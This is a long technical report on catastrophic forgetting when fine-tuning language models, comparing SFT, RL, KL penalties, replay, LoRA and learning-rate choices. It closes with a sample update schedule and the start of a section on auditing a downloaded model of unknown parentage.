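| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

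Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimate, also forgot little in most cases. But they usually learned less than models trained with GRPO, which makes their low forgetting less impressive.

Chen and colleagues then varied how recently the training answers had been sampled from the model. Training on correct answers sampled from the model before fine-tuning still caused severe forgetting. When they sampled new answers at the start of each pass over the data, the model forgot little or nothing and learned the new task as well as it did with SFT.

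The result of training on the reference model's own answers is hard to reconcile with the theory. Keeping only its correct answers samples from the nearest solution, much like the ideal labels in the toy setting. Yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge had a KL divergence of 39.3 from the reference, compared with 4.1 after RL. This may be because the training set contained at most five answers per prompt, so two passes over it made those answers far more likely than others that were equally good. If so, using labels close to the model's own behaviour doesn't keep the divergence low when the model overfits them.

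### Forward and reverse KL

Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of on-policy training to the direction of the KL divergence between the model and its training target. SFT minimises forward KL, D(target‖model), which penalises the model for assigning low probability to answers in the target. RL with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, D(model‖target), which penalises the model for producing answers that are unlikely under the target. These divergences are training objectives, whereas the predictor of forgetting compares the trained model with the reference.

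Chen and colleagues simulated forgetting with two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. When the model was itself a single bell curve, reverse KL caused more forgetting than forward KL, removing 0.70 of the overlap with the old behaviour compared with 0.64. When the model had two curves, reverse KL moved one towards the new behaviour and left the other almost unchanged, while forward KL removed 0.12 of the old overlap. The two-curve result may seem surprising, since a model can satisfy reverse KL by covering only part of the target. However, reverse KL did begin to cause forgetting when they placed the new behaviour further away.

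Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse the two-curve case mathematically. Let β be the probability that the model gives to old behaviour. If old and new outputs don't overlap, the forward KL on new data alone is

ln( 1/(1 − β) ) + a term that doesn't depend on β.

The first term falls from 1.39 at β = 0.75 to 0.69 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 0, so training removes the old behaviour completely, even if the model had learned it perfectly. Training with reverse KL towards a target that contains a share α of old behaviour settles at β = α.

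Much of the contrast arises because the two objectives have different targets here. If a share λ of the SFT data shows old behaviour, forward KL settles at β = λ and also preserves that behaviour. With reverse KL, replaying old data doesn't change the best solution and only ensures that old behaviour appears in small training batches. In practice, the KL penalty adds old behaviour to RL's target, but RL usually retained old abilities without the penalty, so the analysis can't fully explain those experiments. A language model also receives different prompts for old and new tasks, so it doesn't have to lower the probability of old behaviour to raise that of new behaviour.

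Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, ask why training on a teacher that is always right can cause errors on old tasks. For 2 + 2, both "4" and "four" are correct, but a teacher may strongly prefer one. SFT teaches the model this preference along with the answer. On other prompts, the preference can make a wrong answer in the favoured style score higher than the right one. RL rewards both styles equally. The researchers prove that, in a simple linear model with two possible meanings, SFT causes errors on the old task over some period of training, while RL causes none.

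The proof assumes that the model starts with no preference between styles. This assumption fails in the prime-number example, where 11 makes up 80% of the model's correct answers before RL and 97% after. RL can therefore change a model's style too, although it doesn't copy a teacher's.

### How well the KL law holds elsewhere

Chen and colleagues tested the KL law on 18 combinations of model, task and training method, and found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. RL had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting for every model and task. But when they compared SFT on a larger model's answers with SFT on the original model's own answers, the method with the higher divergence caused less forgetting in four of the six comparisons.

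The size of the divergence also meant different things on different tasks:

| Model and training | KL | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on its own answers, general knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama 1B, SFT on a larger model's answers, general knowledge | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, RL, arithmetic puzzles | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 1B, RL, arithmetic puzzles | 70.6 | −0.6 |

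Longer answers may explain part of this, because the divergence adds up over tokens unless researchers average it. A divergence that looks safe on one task can come with serious forgetting on another.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the law on models that had to learn from documents. RL doesn't readily apply here, because reading a news article produces no right or wrong answer to reward. The paper's method, DiSC, uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. The teacher is given the earlier part of a document and predicts the tokens of the next sentence. The student is given only that sentence and learns to match the teacher's predictions, so it has to store what the earlier text said.

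Training Qwen2.5-7B on invented news with DiSC raised its score on questions about the new facts from 15.5% to 44.2%. Its instruction-following score fell by 3.0 points and its mathematics score by 5.5. Ordinary fine-tuning, at the learning rate that gave the highest news score, reached 40.9% on the news questions but lowered instruction following by 14.9 points and mathematics by 25.4. With a lower learning rate, ordinary fine-tuning reached 36.3% and lowered the other two scores by 4.0 and 4.6 points.

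They then correlated forgetting with KL divergence on the training documents, across several fine-tuning methods.

| Model and documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, invented news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 7B, invented news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation, including the negative ones that seem to contradict the law, is based on only six points. With so few, the 95% confidence interval around 0.54 runs from about −0.48 to 0.94, so none of these results reliably differs from zero. The study is therefore a better reason to test the law in this setting than to reject it.

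It also suggests that some abilities are easier to lose than others. Instruction following, mathematics and coding had improved most between the base and chat models, and they generally declined most under further fine-tuning. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth. These figures are somewhat inflated because the chat model's score is used to calculate both the gain and the loss. Still, an engineer has good reason to test recently added abilities first.

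*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO, an RL method, with a method that searches for better weights by making random changes to them. KL tracked forgetting closely for the random search but not for GRPO. The GRPO result is weaker evidence against KL as a predictor of forgetting than it seems, because GRPO's accuracy on old tasks stayed stable, so there was little forgetting to predict.

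*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL divergence measured on the old task limits how much reward the model can lose on that task. Controlling divergence on the new task protects the old one only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. For example, a model could answer every chemistry question as it did before and still stop refusing harmful requests.

### When SFT forgets little

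SFT's poor results also depend heavily on its settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated several of the earlier comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches. In one test of tool use, these settings lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more on old abilities. The paper also revisited the general-knowledge test on Llama 8B, where SFT had caused a drop of 38.5 points, and found that with different settings SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting.

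This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding that a lower learning rate prevented SFT from reaching the same score. It may also affect the results from Shenfeld and colleagues, who tried no SFT learning rate below 0.00001 on their language models.

On-policy training still has an advantage on some tasks. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with SDFT, in which a copy of the model that has seen the example answer guides the model's own attempts. They chose settings for both methods by adding the gain on the new task to the change in old abilities. On science questions, SFT gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on old abilities, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On bar-exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, but it too caused severe forgetting at high ones.

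These results suggest that a model can retain old abilities without training on its own answers. They are compatible with the KL law, because gentler SFT probably changes the model's outputs less. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, neither weight change nor new-task loss predicted which runs would forget badly. Weight change was also a poor predictor in the toy setting.

RL's tendency to cause little forgetting may also be partly specific to text. *CFA* (2026) trained four text-only models with RL on single tasks, and their average scores on other tests changed by less than one point, though one test fell by 7.2%. Models that handle images forgot much more.

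### RL forgets its own earlier successes

A model can keep its old benchmark scores during RL and still lose skills it acquired earlier in the same run. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, measure this with two quantities, calculated for each prompt and then averaged. Here m(t) is the chance of a correct answer at checkpoint t, and m* is its highest value so far.

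- Attained gain = m* − m(0)
- Unrecovered loss = m* − m(t)

If the model's success rate on a prompt goes from 20% to 70% and then falls to 50%, the attained gain is 50 points and the unrecovered loss is 20 points. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show just the difference between these, a net gain of 30 points. Because m* is a maximum, noise in the estimated success rates tends to inflate both the attained gain and the unrecovered loss, so they are most useful for comparing runs tested in the same way.

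Forgetting can occur even when the set of prompts never changes. GRPO samples several answers per prompt, and if all are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The prompts it learns from therefore change during training. Later updates can make the model fail on a prompt it had mastered, and if it no longer produces any correct answers to that prompt, RL has none to reward.

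To isolate the effect of this shifting sequence, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT. They trained one model on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled, so that only the order differed. In all six combinations of model and subject, the original order produced a higher attained gain but also a higher unrecovered loss. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the original order led to an unrecovered loss of 7.9 points and a final accuracy of 23.2%, compared with 3.6 points and 26.0% after shuffling.

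Shuffling isn't possible during RL because the model hasn't generated its future answers yet, but earlier answers can be replayed. Shen and colleagues stored the model's earlier correct answers and, at each RL step, added an SFT loss on some of them, favouring prompts that the model rarely solved. The table gives percentages of correct answers, with unrecovered loss in points.

| Model and subject | Accuracy, RL | Accuracy, with replay | Unrecovered loss, RL | Unrecovered loss, with replay |
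|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic puzzles | 93.4 | 96.6 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, number puzzles | 31.8 | 58.6 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 23.1 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 34.4 | 41.3 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, coding | 60.5 | 59.6 | 9.1 | 6.6 |

Replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings. The exception was the number puzzles, where the model trained with ordinary RL stopped learning early and so had little to forget. In all eight settings, replay also raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, so the models kept more of the solutions they found only occasionally. Replay often lowered the attained gain, but the reduction in forgetting usually outweighed this. The runs had the same number of training steps, but each step with replay used additional answers, so a comparison at equal compute would be fairer.

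A KL penalty was a less reliable remedy for forgetting than replay. It pulls the model towards the reference model, which never had the abilities that RL added. On mathematics, the penalty limited learning and allowed more unrecovered loss than replay did. On coding, where the original model could already solve most problems in 64 attempts, it preserved the ability to solve most of them.

### Using KL during training

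To estimate the divergence, an engineer can sample answers to new-task prompts from the reference model once, save them, and compare the log probabilities of the saved tokens under the reference model and each checkpoint. If the average is −0.50 under the reference model and −0.62 under the checkpoint, the estimated divergence is 0.12 nats per token. The usual KL penalty in RL measures divergence in the opposite direction, using answers sampled from the current model, so the two numbers aren't interchangeable.

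The KL estimate is most useful for comparing runs that share a reference model and a task. If two such runs reach similar scores on the new task, the engineer should first test the one with the much larger divergence for forgetting. A sudden rise in divergence is also a good reason to save a checkpoint and test it. No published threshold separates safe from unsafe values, so the engineer should test old abilities on several checkpoints with different divergences before relying on KL to rank the rest.

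A low divergence from the reference model doesn't remove the need to test abilities that the new task doesn't exercise. For RL, these tests should include prompts that the model solved earlier in the run, since a low divergence doesn't show that it has kept what it learned during training. An auditor concerned about refusals should test harmful requests directly.

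## Updating a model repeatedly without losing old abilities

How much a model forgets depends heavily on the engineer's choices, such as the learning rate and the source of the example answers. These choices matter more over several updates, because each update starts from the model the previous one produced. The engineer makes them in roughly this order: the starting model, the data, the objective, the learning rate, which weights to train and when to stop.

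### The starting model

A small model trained for long enough runs out of capacity, like the heavily trained one in the background section that could get better at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, which is at most 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters.

They extended the Spanish test to versions of a 6-million-parameter model pretrained on increasing amounts of English text, and to models of several sizes pretrained to the same English loss. They trained each one towards a fixed Spanish loss. Under a weak KL penalty, every model reached the Spanish target but forgot a lot of English. Under a strong penalty, the models forgot less, but the small models and the heavily pretrained ones still hadn't reached the target after 100 passes over the data.

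*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) explains the fragility of heavily trained models differently. Pretraining usually ends with a falling learning rate, which leaves the model in a "sharper" region, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more quickly. This fits another result from Marek and colleagues, who found that among models pretrained to the same loss, those pretrained at a higher learning rate forgot less later. Both explanations could be right, though a lack of room would limit any method, while sharpness should do less harm if fine-tuning takes small steps.

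If two models have the same pretraining loss, the larger one is therefore probably safer to update repeatedly. If the developer has released a checkpoint from before the final fall in the learning rate, it is worth testing too. A high number of training tokens per parameter is a rough warning sign. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model had about 170 tokens per parameter in its main pretraining stage, compared with 17,000 for the most heavily trained model in the capacity experiments.

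### Replay text from the model itself

Replay needs old data, but most developers don't publish their pretraining data. Marek and colleagues instead sample text from the model before the update. In the four-task experiment from the background section, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks for replay, so they stored no old data.

The training loss has two parts:

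L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay,

where λ sets how strongly training protects old behaviour. L_replay can be the ordinary next-token loss on the replay text, or the KL divergence of the new model from the frozen one on that text. On text sampled from the frozen model, both push the new model in the same direction on average. The KL version is less noisy because it uses the full set of probabilities at every position instead of one sampled token.

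The next-token loss and the KL penalty can differ a great deal on text from another source. Suppose the frozen model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after some prompt, but "yes" follows that prompt only 60% of the time in the substitute text. The KL penalty then pulls the model towards 0.9, while the next-token loss pulls it towards 0.6 and so away from its old behaviour.

Marek and colleagues showed this in a real model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document. Although it was a chat model, it produced text much like pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. Llama's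 pretraining data is unpublished, so they used data from Olmo 3 as a substitute.

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model Verilog but lowered its scores on the old questions. The KL penalty almost eliminated this drop, and it worked equally well with self-generated and substitute text. But training on the substitute text with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest this happened because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar dataset in addition to the Verilog. An engineer who replays public data should therefore use the KL penalty.

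In another test, they fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty gave the least forgetting with either real or self-generated text, and the next-token loss was only slightly worse. This is good evidence that a model's own samples can replace its pretraining data. But most of the other experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters and a single new task. The Verilog tests didn't cover refusals or instruction following, and text that resembles web pages may do little to protect either. It seems sensible to add chat prompts, including harmful ones, with the pre-update model's answers.

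The format of the new data can cause forgetting too. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to answer exam questions with a single letter. Training on worked mathematics problems gradually made it start those answers with an explanation. When the researchers gave the mathematics examples a different response format from the exam questions, the model learned the mathematics and mostly kept its old behaviour.

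### Limits on weight movement

An older approach penalises changes to the weights instead of the outputs. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation, which minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)².

Here L_B is the loss on the new task, θ_i is a weight, θ*_i is its value after the old task, and F_i estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. F_i comes from the Fisher information: it is the average squared gradient of the log probability with respect to θ_i. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

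"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tested a penalty on changing weights, which was stronger for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks. The first tests used handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task properly, while the weighted penalty let it learn the new task and remember the earlier ones. On sequences of ten Atari games, an agent with the weighted penalty learned several games, though it scored lower than ten separate agents would have.

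The two-weight model from the background section shows why this method preserves outputs imperfectly. Its score is a times b, with a = 2 and b = 3. We use the squared slopes of the score as the importances, which gives 9 for a and 4 for b.

| Change | Penalty (multiples of λ) | New score (was 6) |
|---|---|---|
| a + 0.2, b + 0.3 | 0.36 | 7.26 |
| a + 0.2, b − 0.3 | 0.36 | 5.94 |
| a + 4, b − 2 | 80 | 6.00 |

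The first two changes have the same penalty, although one moves the score 21 times as far as the other. The last has a huge penalty and no effect on the score. The formula treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for changes to two weights that cancel or reinforce each other. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related problem when they added noise only to the weights whose estimated importance was zero. This should have had no effect, but the agent's game score fell. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights didn't matter.

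A KL penalty on replay text measures the outputs directly, so it avoids this problem for the text it covers. It needs extra computation for the replay text and can miss changes on prompts unlike that text.

### The learning rate

At lower learning rates, models usually forget less but take longer to learn. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned small models to the same loss on Spanish at different rates and found that, once the rate was low, cutting it tenfold required about ten times as many steps without further reducing forgetting. When they used replay, mixing old text into each batch, the models could train at a high rate without much forgetting and reach the target loss much sooner.

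Rofin and colleagues show that slower learning doesn't fully explain why low learning rates help preserve old abilities. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on conversations. When two runs had reached the same training loss, the one with the higher learning rate did worse on six tests of general ability, and its activations had rotated further from the original model's.

Their explanation is that doubling a step's length roughly doubles how far it rotates the activations but lowers the loss by less than twice as much. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the activations by 1°, while a step twice as long lowers it by 0.15 and rotates them by 2°. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes three short steps and 3° of rotation, or two long steps and 4°.

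The rate can also change during training. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, set it to

η = η_base / √(recent training loss),

up to a fixed maximum. The rate at a loss of 4 is half the rate at a loss of 1, so the model takes its smallest steps when the new data surprises it most. They derive this from an upper limit on the forgetting per step, which is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss. The proof covers plain gradient descent, not Adam, so the experiments are the better reason to use it.

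In one experiment, models learned facts about 200 invented authors. The table gives accuracy on questions about those authors and the average change, in points, on four older tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: old tests | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| SFT at a fixed low rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
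| SFT, equal penalty on all weight changes | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| SFT, ignoring surprising tokens | 53.8 | +0.6 | 50.8 | −3.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| SFT with the loss-adjusted rate | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

The loss-adjusted rate was clearly the best of these methods. The fixed low rate did much worse on the new facts, which conflicts with Joshi and colleagues' earlier finding that gentler SFT could match RL's gains with essentially no forgetting. The fixed low rate may just have needed more steps.

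Ignoring surprising tokens prevented almost all learning, because a new author's name or birthplace is bound to be surprising. A milder version may still be useful. Ren and colleagues ignored only tokens that contradicted a confident prediction, such as when the model gave one token a probability of 0.95 but the training text contained another. This reduced the general loss of ability and changed the mathematics score by at most 2.6 points, but it didn't stop the gradual drift in answer format.

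### Training all the weights or using LoRA

Some of the evidence that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning comes from experiments in which it also learned less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* trained BERT, a small model from 2018, on several language tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA, but LoRA's final average accuracy was also lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%.

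LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning can disappear when both methods learn the same amount. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) taught new answers to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On medical questions, the model learned 191 answers and lost 264 old ones with full fine-tuning, and learned 193 and lost 286 with LoRA. The losses were also similar on three other sets of questions. Marek and colleagues found that their 205-million-parameter model learned less mathematics and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. However, they used one low learning rate for every method, and LoRA often needs a higher one.

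*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) offers a convincing explanation for much of the disagreement. Earlier work had compared the methods at the learning rate where each learned the most, and there LoRA did forget less. Liu, Wang and Zhang compared checkpoints from a range of learning rates on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. When fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining, for any LoRA checkpoint they could find a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. GPT-2 models pretrained with AdamW (a common version of Adam) or Muon (a newer optimiser) had a worse trade-off between learning and forgetting when fine-tuned with the other optimiser.

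LoRA variants also differ in how much they forget. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train few parameters, and LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, LoRA forgot the most, after the selection procedure picked an unusually high learning rate. PiSSA, which starts from the leading singular directions of the weights, forgot the most in all 39 comparisons that held the model, size and learning rate fixed. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that adding a penalty to LoRA improved its trade-off between learning and forgetting on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so LoRA alone isn't the best available protection.

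LoRA is still a good choice when memory is limited. It also makes a failed update easy to undo if the adapter is kept in a separate file, because removing the adapter restores the exact starting model. With either LoRA or full fine-tuning, the output matrix is worth protecting. An engineer can leave it frozen with LoRA or raise Adam's epsilon for it in full fine-tuning.

### When to stop

Marek and colleagues stopped their mathematics and Verilog runs when the loss on held-out new data began to rise. Prashant and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best score on the new task. Neither rule takes old abilities into account, and these can keep falling while the model makes its last small gains on the new task.

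A better rule is to set a target for the new task in advance, save several checkpoints around the point where the model reaches it, and test old abilities on each. The engineer then keeps whichever checkpoint meets the target with the least damage to old abilities. A single bad result shouldn't end the run, since old facts sometimes disappear early in training and partly return later.

### On-policy replay and self-distillation

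Over several updates, the engineer also has to protect the skills that earlier updates added. In ordinary replay, the engineer saves some training examples from each update and mixes them into the next. In on-policy replay, the latest checkpoint answers the old prompts again, a scoring rule picks the best answers, and the engineer mixes those into the next round of SFT.

The on-policy replay study by Chen and colleagues tested this on eight tasks in sequence, with old examples equal to 1% of the new data. One version scored answers by each task's own metric, and another by the model's confidence. The study also tested SDFT, the self-distillation method described in the previous section. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the mean of the eight published task scores in the last column.

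| Method | Backward transfer | Published overall score | Mean of task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | −13.93 | 55.02 | 57.68 |
| Ordinary replay | −4.27 | 62.57 | 65.52 |
| SDFT | −1.00 | 61.23 | 61.21 |
| On-policy replay, task metric | −2.29 | 65.45 | 66.10 |
| On-policy replay, confidence | −2.08 | 65.11 | 65.11 |

The last two columns should match, because the study defines the overall score as the mean of the final task scores. They differ for three of the five methods, and this affects the conclusion. On-policy replay with the task metric beats ordinary replay by 2.9 points on the published overall scores, but by only 0.6 on the mean of the task scores. For the Llama model, the lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.9.

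A more serious problem is that, with the confidence rule, Qwen3-8B scores exactly 2.58 points higher than Qwen2.5 on all eight tasks. Separate measurements of two models would almost never differ by the same amount on every task, so the Qwen3-8B results shouldn't count as a replication, and the other results need checking.

If the backward transfer figures are right, on-policy replay roughly halves forgetting compared with ordinary replay. With replay at 10% of the new data, it still led to less forgetting (−0.65 against −1.37), but its published overall score was slightly lower. When Chen and colleagues replayed the model's worst answers instead of its best, backward transfer fell to −3.47, worse than with ordinary replay. The confidence rule did poorly on one set of arithmetic problems because the model was confident in some wrong answers. Scoring against correct answers is safer where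 they are available.

Training with SDFT caused the least forgetting, but the model never learned to summarise meetings well. Its training loss stayed high on that task, on code completion and on simplifying German news, all of which require answers quite unlike the model's usual ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the teacher keeping the model too close to its old behaviour.

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem in SDPO, a different form of self-distillation. In SDPO, the teacher is a copy of the model that also sees extra information, such as a correct solution. The model writes its own answer, and training moves every token towards what the teacher would have written. The paper compared SDPO with the RL method GRPO when training on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn.

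SDPO with a frozen teacher learned quickly, scoring 56.4% on competition mathematics after the first stage, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% before training. But after all four stages, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4% and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

Results depended heavily on how the teacher was updated. When the current model's weights were blended into the teacher at a rate of 5% per step, the model collapsed during the third stage and scored close to zero afterwards. Wang and colleagues think the model and teacher copied and amplified each other's quirks. In training on mathematics alone, refreshing the teacher every ten steps and freezing it in between raised the average score from 65.3 to 71.8, with about the same total updating. Averaging the weights with those of the starting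 model also recovered some of the performance lost on other subjects.

Given these results, self-distillation seems unsuitable as a default way to prevent forgetting, even though it trains on the model's own answers. Like SFT on a teacher's answers, it can teach the model a preferred way of writing along with the skill. For a sequence of SFT updates, ordinary replay with a KL penalty is a more predictable starting point, and on-policy replay is worth trying when there are correct answers to score against.

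### Long sequences and the loss of the ability to learn

Eight tasks is a short sequence for a model that may receive updates for years. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) illustrates how losses can build up. It added four sets of 500 facts to a model with 1.4 billion weights, with each weight constrained to stay very close to its original value. After the three later updates, the model had kept only 31% of its recall of the first set. The study had no unconstrained run for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this loss came from the constraint.

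Repeated training can also make a model worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens per turn and up to 48 rotations. After each rotation, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

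At first, most of the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, probably because the other languages helped. Later, every model got worse. The 5-million-parameter model declined straight after the first rotation, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. They fitted the number of language turns before the decline as

T = 0.000013 · P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These predictions go well beyond the sizes tested, and the decline was small enough for differences between languages to hide it. The three models that trained on all eight languages mixed together also declined, so sudden changes of data aren't the only cause.

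On those figures, a few updates of some million tokens each would hardly matter. Ren and colleagues found problems much sooner with narrower data. After about 100 million tokens of biomedical text, their models learned mathematics, coding and general questions more slowly than before, but not more biomedical text. They trace part of this to the output matrix W, through which the training signal passes on its way back to the other layers. If g is the error in the predicted probabilities, the share that gets through is

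R = average of ‖Wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖².

R fell for the unrelated tasks and stayed fairly steady for biomedical text. Restoring the original output matrix before the next task recovered some of the learning speed and helped most where R had fallen furthest (rank correlation 0.83). Forgetting may explain some of the slower learning, since a model that has lost some mathematics starts further behind. Ren and colleagues don't recommend the reset as a routine repair, because it could also remove what the model had just learned.

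Very little evidence exists yet on how dozens of successive updates affect a model large enough for production use. An engineer can use a small amount of compute to check whether updates are making a model slower to learn. The test is to train a copy of each new checkpoint on the same small task, count the steps it takes to reach a fixed loss, and then discard the copy.

### A schedule for three updates

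Suppose a company wants to teach a chat model medicine, then Verilog, then a new style of customer support.

Before the first update, the engineer saves the original weights, the tokenizer and the chat template. The original model generates two sets of replay text, one of free samples and one of answers to varied chat prompts, including harmful requests. The engineer holds out part of each set for measurement. The engineer also runs every test on the original model and saves each answer.

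During each update, the model trains on the new data and the replay text, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original model on the replay text. A reasonable starting ratio is one replay example for every four new ones, the default used by Marek and colleagues. From the second update on, the mix also includes the latest checkpoint's best answers to prompts from earlier updates. Every few hundred steps, the engineer records the loss on held-out new data, the KL divergence on held-out replay text, and scores on a short test of old abilities and refusals. A sudden jump in any of these is a reason to save a checkpoint and run the full tests on it.

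After each update, the engineer saves the optimiser state, data, settings, random seed and weights (in both fp32 and bf16), then runs the full tests. The limits below are only examples, and a medical product would need stricter ones.

| Check | Limit against the previous checkpoint | Limit against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Each category of old ability | Falls by at most 2 points | Falls by at most 3 points |
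| Skills from earlier updates | Fall by at most 2 points | Stay above the original score |
| Share of harmful requests answered | Rises by at most 0.5 points | Rises by at most 1 point |
| Steps to learn the practice task | No limit | Rise by at most 20% |

The tests need enough questions to enforce these limits. If 10% of answers change between right and wrong, the standard error of a small change in accuracy is about 0.5 points with 4,000 questions. With 400 questions it is about 1.6 points, which is too large to enforce a two-point limit.

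Suppose the three updates give these results, in percent:

| Test | Original | After medicine | After Verilog | After support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 70.0 | 68.6 | 67.2 | 65.9 |
| Medicine | 50.0 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 66.5 |
| Harmful requests answered | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The first two updates pass, but the third fails on two tests. General knowledge fell by 1.3 points in the third update, which is within the limit for a single update, but it is now 4.1 points below the original. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one would have missed this slow decline. In medicine, the third update removed 4.5 points of what the first had taught, and a comparison with the original alone would have hidden this loss because the score is still 16.5 points higher.

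The engineer therefore goes back to the Verilog checkpoint and repeats the support training with a lower learning rate, a stronger KL penalty and more medical replay. This may fix the medical loss, but general knowledge can fall by only another 0.2 points before it reaches the limit. If the second attempt also fails, the engineer can return to the original model and train it on a mix of all three datasets plus the replay text. That takes more computing time but avoids carrying over the losses from the first two updates. Because this produces a new model, it needs the full set of tests, including those the medicine and Verilog checkpoints already passed.

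## Auditing a modified model from its weights and activations

Suppose an auditor has to decide whether to approve a 7-billion-parameter chat model that a company downloaded from a public site. The model's page advertises better customer support but doesn't say which model it was fine-tuned from or what data was used. The auditor first works out which model the developers started from, because a mistake here would make the later steps unreliable. The auditor then compares the two models, uses the differences to form hypotheses about what the fine-tuning taught, and tests those hypotheses by running both models.

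### Finding the parent

Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Uploaders can name a model's parent, but the site neither requires this nor checks it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of the models document no parent.

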